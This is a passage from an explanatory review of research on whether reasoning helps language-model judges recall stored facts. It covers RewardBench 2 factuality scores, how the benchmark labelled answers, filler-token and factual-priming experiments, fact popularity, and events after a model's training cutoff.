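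All the hybrid judges in these two studies are small, and reasoning might help larger ones either more or less. A larger model can use more facts without reasoning, which leaves less to gain, but it may also store more latent facts that reasoning could retrieve. The only evidence so far from larger models comes from Davidson and colleagues, who found no improvement in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, and many of the facts in those tests were isolated numbers.

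### Scalar and generative models on RewardBench 2

Scalar reward models do well at catching factual errors on RewardBench 2 even though they write nothing before giving a score, which suggests that reasoning first isn't essential for this task. In the factuality part of the benchmark, a judge must pick the one accurate answer among four, so guessing gives 25%. The table compares factuality and mathematics scores for some of the models that Malik and colleagues tested.

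| Model | Kind | Factuality | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | Language-model judge | 87.2% | 72.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 84.6% | 77.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Language-model judge | 82.7% | 74.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | Scalar | 76.2% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Language-model judge | 75.5% | 89.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Language-model judge | 73.3% | 75.0% |
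| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Language-model judge | 67.4% | 85.2% |

The two Gemini models are well ahead in mathematics, but on factuality both score lower than a scalar model with only 3 billion parameters. These scores are from 2025 and may not hold for newer models.

The models differ in size, training data and how they give verdicts, so the comparison is not a controlled test of reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly stores far more facts than a model with 3 billion parameters, so the smaller model's slightly higher score must depend on something other than how many facts it stores.

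Training data is one likely cause. Malik and colleagues trained their own scalar models on two collections of preferences, Tulu and Skywork. Among those built from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the best one trained on Tulu scored 75.4% on factuality, and the best one trained on Skywork scored 62.5%. Both began with the same stored knowledge, so most of the 13-point difference probably comes from what the training taught them to reward. For models trained on both collections, moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised the score by only 7 points.

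The Tulu collection contains 270,000 comparisons in which GPT-4o picked the better answer. GPT-4o also provided the first labels for the benchmark's factuality items. Some of the advantage may therefore come from learning to agree with GPT-4o, even where GPT-4o is wrong. Tulu is more than three times the size of the Skywork collection, which could also explain part of the difference.

Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, found a similar advantage for generative models in mathematics. On pairs of long solutions, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose correctly 90.2% of the time, while most scalar models scored around 70%.

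They also tested how well judges find factual errors in long answers. Gemini 2.5 wrote answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The researchers then made two copies of each answer and inserted a false statement in one and a similar but true statement at the same place in the other. The copies were otherwise identical.

GPT-4o did relatively well on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, but its accuracy generally fell as the answers got longer. It also missed more errors in the middle of an answer than at the beginning or end. A scalar model from the Skywork family handled long answers better, though it was more accurate when the error came near the end.

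GPT-4o's decline suggests that it overlooked errors in longer answers that it could have recognised in shorter ones, since a false statement is no more obscure in a longer text. A reasoning trace that went through the claims one at a time might help, but Huang and colleagues did not compare judges with reasoning on and off.

### How RewardBench 2 decides what is true

Scores on factuality also depend on how the benchmark's makers decided which answers were accurate. Malik and colleagues started with questions that people had asked chatbots and collected answers from nine language models. GPT-4o labelled each answer as accurate or inaccurate. The researchers then built sets of one accurate and three inaccurate answers, and asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of the four was most accurate. They dropped the items on which the two models disagreed, about 30%. They spot-checked some examples but describe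 no systematic check against reference sources.

This procedure favours facts that language models already know. In a simplified picture, Claude 3.7 Sonnet either knows the right answer and agrees with GPT-4o's label, or guesses at random among four answers. A random guess disagrees with the label three times out of four, so for 30% of the items to drop out, Claude must have been guessing on 40% of all the items. Only a quarter of those guessed items remain, so their share of the benchmark falls from 40% to about 14%.

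The items that dropped out probably included many absent facts, where reasoning couldn't help, and may also have included latent facts, where it could help most. The benchmark may therefore make judges look more reliable on facts than they are and hide some of the benefit of reasoning.

If both labelling models make the same factual error, the item stays in the benchmark with the wrong label, and a judge that gets the fact right loses a point. GPT-4o also wrote some of the answers it later labelled. If it wrote a false claim because it had learned the claim as fact, it would probably accept the claim when checking it.

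Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score shows that something besides knowledge affects the results. It chose the answer labelled as accurate in every item that survived the filter, yet it scored only 73.3% when tested as a judge. Some of those earlier choices were probably lucky guesses, but in the simplified picture, having to guess again would lower its score only to about 89%, which leaves another 16 points to explain.

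The way the researchers asked the question could explain much of this gap. During labelling, they asked which answer was most accurate. When testing judges, they asked which answer was best, or had the judge rate each answer separately from 1 to 10, which often produced ties. A judge that knows the facts can therefore lose points by weighing other qualities or by giving answers the same rating. Reasoning could likewise change the score by making a judge pay more or less attention to accuracy.

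### Errors written to order

Many of the wrong answers in RewardBench 2 came from models that the researchers had told to make subtle factual errors. The paper reports 269 items with these deliberate errors and 213 with errors that models made on their own, slightly more in total than the final 475. The sets that Malik and colleagues built using only natural errors were harder for reward models.

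Deliberate errors are probably easier for a judge to catch than natural ones. A model told to include an error will usually change a fact it could have stated correctly, such as the number of innings in a cricket match, and another model could probably state that fact correctly too. A natural error is more likely to involve something the model hasn't learned, and other models may not have learned it either. If reasoning helps a judge catch deliberate errors, it may help less with the errors chatbots make without being told to.

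The mixture of errors affects comparisons between judges less than it affects the scores themselves. Malik and colleagues built the sets in several ways, and reward models' scores on the different versions correlated at more than 0.85. They also tried taking all four answers from the same model, so that a judge couldn't pick out the accurate one by recognising a stronger writer, but this made no clear difference to how hard the items were.

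JudgeBench's knowledge items avoid some of these problems. They are multiple-choice questions, which normally come with an answer key, so the labels don't have to depend on whether two language models agree. The judge also compares full attempts at solving a problem, where errors can occur without anyone asking for them.

But JudgeBench has a different weakness as a test of factual recall. College-level physics or chemistry questions may require a calculation as well as a stored fact, so a judge can often reject a wrong answer by finding a mistake in the working.

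## Does thinking help a model recall facts it has stored?

Short factual questions, such as "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?", test recall more directly than college-level problems because they have no intermediate steps to check. Reasoning helps models answer them, even though there seems to be little to reason about. The best evidence comes from *Thinking to Recall*, in which Gekhman and colleagues tested three hybrid models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B) with reasoning on and off.

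### Answers that appear only with reasoning

The models answered 2,000 questions without access to search. Half came from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, which is a benchmark of hard factual questions. The other half came from EntityQuestions, which puts names into templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" The researchers used four templates, which ask for an author, a spouse, a manufacturer or a record label, because these have too many possible answers to guess easily. They sampled 100 answers per question.

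Their main measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model has probability $p$ of answering correctly on each attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Since $p$ is unknown, researchers estimate pass@k from $n$ sampled answers, of which $c$ are correct:

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong.

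Reasoning could raise accuracy on single attempts either by making a fairly common correct answer more common, or by producing a correct answer that the model almost never gives without reasoning. Large values of $k$ help distinguish these two cases, as some invented figures show.

| Correct answer | Reasoning | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One the model often gives | Off | 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% |
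| One the model often gives | On | 30% | 97.2% | over 99.9% |
| One the model almost never gives | Off | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| One the model almost never gives | On | 2% | 18.3% | 86.7% |

If the model already gives the correct answer fairly often, 100 attempts will include it with or without reasoning, so reasoning can't raise pass@100. A large gain at $k = 100$ therefore suggests that reasoning helps the model give correct answers it would almost never give otherwise.

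Gekhman and colleagues found higher pass@k with reasoning for every model on both sets of questions, and the gap often widened as $k$ grew. Pass@k nearly doubled in some cases, such as for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified.

Reasoning could also produce gains at large $k$ simply by making a model's guesses more varied, so that more of them are right by luck over 100 attempts. Calderon and colleagues checked for this in their study of Wikipedia facts, where each model responded eight times to every question. With thinking on, six models trained to think, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave consistently correct responses to more questions, which more varied guessing wouldn't produce. More varied guessing could explain the results for three Gemma 3 models, which had no such training and were only prompted to think step by step. They got at least one response right on more questions, but were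 consistently right on fewer.

Thinking also helped much more when the model had stored the fact. It let the models trained to think recover 40–65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly, but less than 20% of the facts that they had failed to reproduce in the storage test. For the strongest models, the share of all facts that they had stored but could not recall fell to 11–12%.

Breaking a question into steps doesn't seem to explain much of why reasoning helps models recall facts. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one fact. Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that reasoning helped more on questions that need more than one, but there were too few of those to rule out a difference.

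### What meaningless text can do

Gekhman and colleagues ran experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash to find out why reasoning helps. One possibility is that the extra tokens help by giving the model more forward passes, regardless of their content. The researchers call this a computational buffer.

Researchers replaced each reasoning trace with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer. This filler raised accuracy on single answers from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

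The gains from meaningless filler text are surprisingly large. With its own reasoning traces, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9%, on slightly reduced sets of 975 and 961 questions. Filler therefore seems to provide most of the benefit of reasoning for a single answer. But filler of any length fell short of real reasoning on a summary measure that gives more weight to large $k$, the number of attempts.

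Some of the gain might come from turning reasoning on, even with nothing useful in the trace, if the model's training included more examples in that mode. The researchers therefore also tried a trace with just one "Let me think." Full-length filler did consistently better, so the extra computation must matter too.

More filler is not always better. On SimpleQA-Verified, performance improved up to about 2,048 tokens and then declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384.

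One question was when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. With reasoning off, the model answered 2019. With reasoning on, it gave the correct year, 2018, although its trace only restated the question and planned a search that it couldn't run. With long filler instead, it also answered 2018, but with a single "Let me think." it answered incorrectly.

### How related facts help

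Reasoning traces for short factual questions often mention facts about the same subject. Gekhman and colleagues propose that mentioning these facts makes the answer easier to retrieve, an effect they call factual priming. The name comes from research on human memory, where thinking of one concept can make related ones easier to recall.

To test whether the facts in a reasoning trace help a model answer, researchers used a language model to extract the facts from each trace. They removed any that repeated the question or stated its answer, then gave the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash as extra context with reasoning off. The control was meaningless text of similar length. The facts helped much more than the control and recovered most of the pass@k gain from reasoning. When the researchers put the facts into the reasoning trace instead, the model did even better, and on EntityQuestions it matched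 full reasoning with much less text.

When asked to name the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, the model answered Jitari Malla. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then deleted the statement that Birendra was the tenth king and gave the model the other facts with reasoning off, and it again answered correctly. When they gave it meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

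The example also involves some inference. Once the model has listed the first nine kings, it no longer has to work out who was tenth and only needs to recall who followed the ninth. The Oskvold case, where the ferry is the cue, is closer to pure priming.

The filter left in facts that mentioned the answer without linking it to the question, and simply seeing a name could make the model more likely to choose it. A stricter filter removed every fact that mentioned the answer. The remaining facts helped less, but still more than the meaningless text did.

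### When the recalled facts are false

A model can also invent the facts in its reasoning trace. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash use a search engine to check each fact extracted from the traces. They called a trace clean if all its facts were correct and hallucinated if at least one was false. They excluded traces that had no facts or had facts the checker could not verify. According to their June 2026 summary, a manual check of 20 verdicts found no mistakes, though that is a small sample for an audit of hundreds of thousands of traces.

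| Questions | Correct answers after clean traces | Correct answers after traces with a false fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

These gaps probably overstate the harm from false facts, because obscure questions tend to produce more false facts and more wrong answers. To control for this, the researchers compared traces with and without false facts for the same question. They kept only questions with at least ten traces of each kind and dropped those where every answer was right or every answer was wrong.

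They plotted each question's accuracy after hallucinated traces (vertical axis) against its accuracy after clean traces (horizontal axis). If false facts made no difference, the points would lie around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions, which suggests that even on the same question, wrong answers are more common after traces that contain false facts.

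The slopes may fall below 1 partly because of noise, so they are weaker evidence than they look. With only ten clean traces, a question's measured accuracy can easily be off by 15 points by chance, and random error on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line even when there is no real effect.

The comparison also doesn't show that the false fact caused the wrong answer. If a model confuses two people with the same surname, the confusion may produce both a false birthplace in the trace and the wrong spouse in the answer. Inserting a false fact into a trace that had none would test this more directly.

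Even so, an answer is more likely to be correct when the facts in its trace are correct. Gekhman and colleagues estimated how accurate Gemini 2.5 Flash would be if it kept only certain traces.

| Traces kept | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Those that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Those that state only correct facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

An ungrounded judge could apply the rule in the middle row but not the one in the last row, because the researchers needed a search engine to find the false facts.

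### Training a model to recall

Developers train reasoning models mainly on math and code problems, which may not teach them to recall stored facts well. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* tested whether practice on trivia would help. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on questions from TriviaQA. The model wrote a reasoning trace and an answer, but the reward depended only on the answer. The model received a full reward if the answer matched the reference exactly and half if it only contained the reference.

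| Questions | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.1% |

These scores allow for differences in format. Another model extracts a single answer from each response, and the response counts as correct if that answer contains the reference answer.

The gain outside TriviaQA suggests that the model learned something general about recall. Some of the larger gain on TriviaQA may come from facts the training and test questions share. On SimpleQA, where the model had stored very few of the facts to begin with, the improvement was too small to be statistically significant.

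The traces did not become noticeably better to a human reader. Their average length rose only from 94 to 107 tokens, and the trained model often just stated the correct answer earlier. It may have learned which of its first guesses to trust, which would also be useful in a judge.

In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write out connecting facts. Each model received a question and up to ten retrieved facts, none of which mentioned the answer, and added facts of its own. A separate model with fixed weights answered from the combined list, and the first model earned a reward when that answer was right.

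The added facts raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on three sets of multi-step questions from 24.4% to 31.3%. Gains on sets of single-fact questions were smaller, such as a rise from 18.0% to 18.8% on PopQA. A language model rated over 80% of the added facts as factual links that the retrieved material did not already imply. The results support the idea that writing down stored facts helps, but the retrieved material gave the models cues that an ungrounded judge would not have.

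### Why some reasoning models hallucinate more

Several 2025 results seem to point the other way. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) compared six reasoning models with similar models that had not been trained to reason at length. The reasoning models made more factual errors on three benchmarks. One of these, the question-answering part of HaluEval, closely resembles judging, because the model has to say which of two answers to a question is factually correct.

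Li and Ng also examined 200 HaluEval items that DeepSeek-V3 got right and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, got wrong. Most of R1's errors came from incorrect steps in its reasoning. The sample can't show how often reasoning goes wrong, because it leaves out the items that R1 got right and V3 got wrong.

DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 have different weights, so this comparison mixes the effect of writing a reasoning trace with the effect of the training that taught R1 to write one. Training can make a model worse at factual questions both with and without reasoning, even if the model still answers better with reasoning on.

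Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* that the result depends on how developers train the model. Some developers first train it to imitate long worked solutions, then use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Others use only one of these stages. The table shows accuracy before and after each change for some of their comparisons.

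| Change | Training stages | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 | Both | 23.8% to 28.5% | 76.8% to 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B to DAPO-Qwen-32B | Reinforcement learning only | 9.7% to 5.9% | 64.1% to 58.5% |
| MiMo-7B-Base to MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 4.9% to 1.8% | 45.4% to 15.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B to its DeepSeek-R1 distillation | Imitation only | 7.2% to 3.9% | 63.2% to 47.2% |
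| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off to on | Both (same weights) | 5.8% to 6.7% | 61.1% to 65.1% |

The MiMo model's 30-point fall on TriviaQA doesn't mean it forgot two-thirds of what it knew. Models trained only with reinforcement learning were more likely to repeat themselves without making progress, or give a final answer that didn't match their reasoning. Models trained only by imitation also tended to get stuck repeating the same thoughts.

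The Qwen3-32B row is the only one that isolates the effect of reasoning, and it shows a gain on both tests. In *From Storage to Access*, Ying and colleagues made a similar comparison by giving Qwen3-8B the same retrieved facts with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised its score from 50.9% to 60.1% on TriviaQA and from 19.6% to 22.3% on PopQA, but lowered it by about 2 or 3 points on two of the three sets of multi-step questions they used for training.

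The studies are mostly compatible. Some kinds of reasoning training seem to damage a model's factual accuracy, while switching reasoning on usually helps a well-trained model recall facts. But the gain for a single answer can be small. Qwen3-32B improved by less than 1 point on SimpleQA in Yao and colleagues' test, although its pass@k on the verified version of the benchmark nearly doubled at some values of $k$.

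### From answering to judging

Pass@k isn't useful for evaluating a judge that chooses between two answers, because a judge that flips a coin will pick the right one at least once in ten attempts 99.9% of the time. The relevant measure is accuracy on a single attempt, where the gains from reasoning are smaller.

Reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on single answers by about 7 points on SimpleQA-Verified and 11 on EntityQuestions. If the model recalled the same facts when judging pairs, and guessed when it couldn't, reasoning would raise its accuracy on pairs by half as much, or roughly 4 and 6 points.

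The real gain may well be smaller, because the judge doesn't have to produce the answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues compared several ways of using a model to rank answers without a reasoning trace. In one, they used the probability that the model would write each answer. In another, they showed the model each answer, asked whether it was correct, and used the probability that it would reply "True". The second method ranked answers better for all three models and all four types of question. Seeing the answer thus makes some latent facts usable without reasoning, which leaves fewer for reasoning to recover.

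Calderon and colleagues report that thinking raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reversed questions, such as the one about Oasis, and by 12 points on direct questions. A judge may not need that extra help, since the reversed questions were no harder than the direct ones in multiple choice.

Seeing an answer can also mislead a model. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and the model was far more likely to write "BMW" (76%) than "Volvo" (1%). When asked whether each possible answer was correct, it gave both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" a 98% probability of being correct. A reasoning trace might resolve the confusion by mentioning that the Volvo B58 is a bus, or make it worse by describing BMW's engine.

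The same study asked the models to write down a score for each answer, on scales such as 1 to 10. These written scores worked poorly in early trials, so the researchers used the probability the model assigned to "True" instead. Many generative judges have to give their verdicts as written scores, so they may make worse use of what they recognise than these results suggest.

A model that recalls more facts when it answers questions is not necessarily a better judge of other models' answers. DeepSeek-R1 answered questions better than DeepSeek-V3 in Yao and colleagues' tests, but it was worse at choosing between two answers in Li and Ng's. The studies used different questions, so the change from answering to choosing may not be why the results differed.

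A more direct test would start with facts that a hybrid model has stored but can't recall without reasoning. Researchers could put each fact into a pair of matched answers, like the two Oskvold biographies, and have the model judge the pairs with reasoning on and off. None of the studies described so far has done this. Zhang and colleagues' tests of Qwen3 judges and Davidson and colleagues' tests of fact verification come closest. They found limited gains or none, but neither separated facts the model could recall only with reasoning from those it could recall without reasoning or had never stored.

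## Does the benefit depend on how well known the fact is?

When models answer questions, reasoning adds more correct answers about obscure subjects than about famous ones, as long as the model has stored the facts. We mostly have to infer from question answering whether the same is true of judges, because hardly anyone has measured how judges' accuracy varies with how well known the facts are.

### How researchers measure popularity

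A model is more likely to learn a fact that appears often in its training text. Those appearances are hard to count. Many developers don't publish their training text, and even when they do, a researcher would have to work out which person each mention of a name like "Michael Jordan" refers to.

Researchers use proxies for popularity, most commonly the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Other proxies are the number of links to that page and the number of statements about the subject in Wikidata, a public database of facts.

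These proxies measure how well known a subject is, which can differ from how well known a particular fact about it is. Napoleon's page gets many views, but his tailor's name may appear in only a few books. Calderon and colleagues, who used page views, call them a reasonable but imperfect proxy and expect a more direct measure to show an even stronger effect of popularity.

### What earlier models knew

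*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on subjects whose page views vary widely. The questions come from templates filled with 16 kinds of fact from Wikidata, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. Ten models answered them from memory.

GPT-3, the strongest model, got 35% of all the questions right, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. On those 4,000 questions, a model with 20 billion parameters scored 16%, against 15% for a related model with 6 billion. Mallen and colleagues concluded that no practical increase in model size would help much with obscure facts.

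Popularity mattered less for some kinds of fact. Models often named the right country or sport even for obscure subjects, probably because they could guess it from the subject's name. A judge could reject a wrong answer in the same way, without having memorized the fact.

In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested 16 models on 18,000 questions about popular ("head"), middling ("torso") and obscure ("tail") facts. The models had particular trouble with the middling and obscure facts, so in 2023 even moderate obscurity was enough to cause problems.

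Popularity still matters for some newer models. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), DeepSeek V3.2's share of correct statements rose from 37% for the least popular subjects to 48% for the most popular. Llama 4 Scout showed no such trend, with shares between 43% and 46%. It also left out over 90% of the reference facts at every level of popularity, so it had little room to do worse on obscure subjects.

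A wrong answer to a PopQA question doesn't show whether the fact is absent from the model or only latent.

### Rare facts in the strongest models

Calderon and colleagues tested storage and recall separately. They showed the models the original Wikipedia text when testing storage, and left it out of the four questions that tested recall. The 13 models were versions of Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and four sizes of the open model Gemma 3.

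The researchers compared facts from the most-viewed 20% of pages with facts from the least-viewed 20%. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of only 5 points. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Thinking added 11.3 and 20.1 points. Converted into shares of all the facts in each group, the figures are:

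| State of the fact in Gemini-3-Pro | Popular facts | Rare facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recalled without thinking | 84.2% | 59.8% |
| Recalled only with thinking | 11.2% | 19.0% |
| Stored but not recalled | 4.1% | 15.7% |
| Not stored | 0.5% | 5.5% |

Among the rare facts that this model couldn't immediately recall, latent ones (the two middle rows) were about six times as common as ones it hadn't stored. In 2022, by contrast, it seemed natural to assume that models had never learned most obscure facts. The 2022 questions were different, though, so part of the change may come from the test.

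Thinking recovered more rare facts than popular ones, but only because there were more rare facts that were stored but couldn't be recalled directly. Of the stored facts that Gemini-3-Pro couldn't recall directly, thinking recovered about 73% of the popular ones and 55% of the rare ones. So such facts seem to be harder to recover if they are rare.

The gains in the table are probably somewhat too high, because they count facts that the model recalled only with thinking but don't subtract facts that it recalled only without thinking. With a borderline fact, a model may also pass the four questions in one run and fail them in the next by chance, and the fact counts as a gain if the pass comes in the run with thinking. Rare facts are probably borderline more often, which would exaggerate the difference between the two groups.

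"Rare" here also means rare among Wikipedia facts. Even the least-viewed pages in the study have an opening section of at least 50 words, and Calderon and colleagues describe the facts as relatively prominent. The results support the claim that rare Wikipedia facts are mostly latent in the strongest models, but they don't support the same claim about facts that appear only in a local newspaper or a company's annual report.

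### Weaker and stronger models

The benefit of thinking also depends on how much a model has stored. The table shows results for six of the models on popular and rare facts combined.

| Model | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Stored but not recalled | Not stored, right with thinking | Not stored, not answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
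| GPT-5 | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 0.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 43.5% | 20.3% | 19.0% | 3.2% | 14.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 0.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.4% | 3.6% | 28.9% | 0.4% | 56.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 85.2% |

The smallest Gemma model gained almost nothing from thinking. It had stored few of the facts, so thinking had little to recover. GPT-5 gained the most of these six models. Gemini-3-Pro gained less, partly because it could already recall more facts without thinking.

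The benefit seems to depend on a model's training as well as on which facts it has stored. Gemma 3 27B had plenty of latent facts, but thinking recovered only about a fifth of them, compared with roughly half for GPT-5-mini. Thinking narrowed the gap between popular and rare facts in eight of the 13 models, but not in the four Gemma models or GPT-4.1-mini, none of which had special training in thinking. A judge without such training may therefore get little help with rare facts, even if it has stored them.

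In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues compared the benefit across models with a measure they call Ω. For each number of attempts $k$ from 1 to 100, they calculated the percentage by which reasoning raised pass@k. Ω is the average of these 100 percentages, weighted by $k$, so the result for 100 attempts counts 100 times as much as the result for one.

Ω fell as models became more capable, and it was highest for Qwen3-32B, the weakest of the three models Gekhman and colleagues tested. It was also consistently higher on SimpleQA-Verified than on EntityQuestions. They suggest that reasoning adds more in these cases because weaker models make poorer use of their stored knowledge when they answer directly, and because the facts in SimpleQA-Verified are harder to retrieve.

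This agrees with the idea that reasoning helps most where direct recall is poor, but Ω is weak evidence for it. Because Ω measures relative improvement, the same gain in points gives a higher Ω when the starting accuracy is lower. For single answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning gave a relative improvement in accuracy of about 35% on SimpleQA-Verified and 25% on EntityQuestions. In percentage points, which matter more for a judge, the gain was larger on EntityQuestions (about 11, compared with 7 on SimpleQA-Verified). Ω also gives over half of its weight to results for more than 70 attempts.

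### Famous, middling and absent facts

If reasoning mainly helps the model recall facts it has stored but does not readily produce, it should help little with famous facts, most with moderately well-known ones, and not at all with facts the model never stored. The data support part of this prediction.

Famous facts benefit less. Gemini-3-Pro's gain of 11 points isn't negligible, but the recall test was so strict that a famous fact could fail because of one awkward reversed question.

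The peak in benefit for moderately well-known facts is untested. Calderon and colleagues compared only the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of Wikipedia pages. Gemini-3-Pro gained more on the rare facts, so its peak, if there is one, may be among facts from the least-viewed pages or even rarer ones. For a weaker model, the peak should come at more famous facts, because the model won't have stored many of the rare ones. Calderon and colleagues found much larger storage gaps between popular and rare facts in small models such as Gemma 3 4B.

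For facts that a model hasn't stored, the gain is close to zero. Thinking led to correct answers on unstored facts in 0.3% of all cases for Gemini-3-Pro and 3.2% for GPT-5-mini. Inference, lucky guesses and gaps in the storage test can all produce such answers, so these results don't show that a model can recall facts its weights don't contain.

### Evidence from judges

If a judge choosing between two answers could recall exactly the facts that Gemini-3-Pro recalled in the tests above, and guessed on the rest, reasoning would raise its accuracy by about 5.6 points on popular facts and 9.5 points on rare ones.

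The real gains are probably smaller. In the larger models, 40–50% of the recall failures were on reversed questions alone, and those questions were no harder than others in multiple choice. The text surrounding an answer may also help a judge. Models reproduced many rare facts when given the Wikipedia paragraph leading up to them, and a chatbot's short biography of an engineer can closely resemble such a paragraph.

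The closest evidence on judges comes from *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026). Four small judges, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, marked single answers as true or false from memory. The researchers then kept only each judge's most confident verdicts, with a cut-off chosen so that at most 20% of the kept verdicts should be wrong. A judge's memory was more useful if they could keep more of its verdicts. Each range in the table runs from the worst judge to the best.

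| Questions | Verdicts kept on Qwen3-8B's answers | Verdicts kept on Llama-3.1-70B's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 47–87% | 48–84% |
| PopQA | 3–21% | 5–15% |
| Natural Questions | 1–22% | 2–22% |

The judges did worse on PopQA than on TriviaQA, as we would expect if they struggle with obscure subjects. But they did just as badly on Natural Questions, where popular subjects dominate according to Mallen and colleagues, so something besides popularity must affect these figures.

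When the judges could search the web for evidence, Badshah and colleagues could keep every verdict on Qwen3-8B's PopQA answers, but only 14–83% of those on its Natural Questions answers. This suggests that on PopQA the judges mainly lacked the facts, while Natural Questions posed other difficulties too. The researchers didn't compare judges with reasoning on and off, so their results can't show whether reasoning would have supplied any of the missing facts.

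Answering true-or-false questions is also close to what a judge does. *CommonWhy* (2026) cites earlier work in which models became less accurate on such questions as the subjects became less popular. Those questions combined a fact about a subject with common sense, so they didn't test recall alone. In *CommonWhy*'s own tests, which asked for explanations, models did worse on less popular subjects even though both groups of questions required the same kinds of inference. Some explanations reached the right conclusion but included false facts, and this problem was worse for less popular subjects. A judge that reasons about an obscure subject may recover a latent fact, but it is also more likely to invent facts.

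Accuracy also varies by field, though this evidence again comes from models stating facts. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) checked a large collection of facts that GPT-4.1 had written from memory, moving from one subject to related ones. About 75% were correct. The model did worst in business and sports, where many facts are numbers or change over time. Reasoning seems unlikely to help much with isolated figures such as a company's yearly revenue, as with the share-index prices in Davidson and colleagues' tests. These studies don't compare judges across languages.

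### Events after the training cutoff

The clearest examples of facts missing from a model's weights are the outcomes of events that happened after its training data ends, because the text reporting them didn't exist when the developers collected the data. If a judge has to decide which of two evenly matched teams won last month's final, more reasoning won't help.

For recent events, popularity is a misleading guide to what a model has learned. A major election can bring millions of views to a Wikipedia page within days, but training data that ended the month before contains no reports of the result.

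Reasoning can still help with some facts about events after the training text ends, because the text already contained the relevant information. For example, a model may have read which city will host a future Olympics, and it could work out the date of an election that the law fixes years in advance.

Outdated information about a fact can make a judge less accurate than no information at all. Suppose a town elected a new mayor after the judge's training data ended, and the judge compares an answer that names the new mayor with one that names the old one. If the judge learned the old mayor's name in training, it will probably choose the outdated answer, and across many such pairs it could score well below the 50% expected from guessing. Reasoning might help if the judge infers that an election has taken place since then. It could then rely less on what it learned, though it still couldn't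 tell who won. Calderon and colleagues left out facts that change over time, so their results don't cover this problem.

One response in their study shows how a model can go wrong on a recent event. The question was which institution received the fossil "Apex" on loan in December 2024, probably near the end of the model's training data. Without thinking, Gemini-2.5-Pro replied that the loan had taken place in December 2022 and declined to answer. It attributed this date to "the provided information", although the question did not contain it. A judge that made the same mistake would reject a correct answer and give a false date as its reason.

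## Why do judges write convincing arguments for false claims?

A language model writes each sentence to fit the text before it, and an argument for a false claim can fit that text just as well as an argument for a true one. A judge may therefore fail by writing a misleading argument in its own reasoning trace, or by accepting one that comes with the answer.

### How a judge talks itself into a verdict

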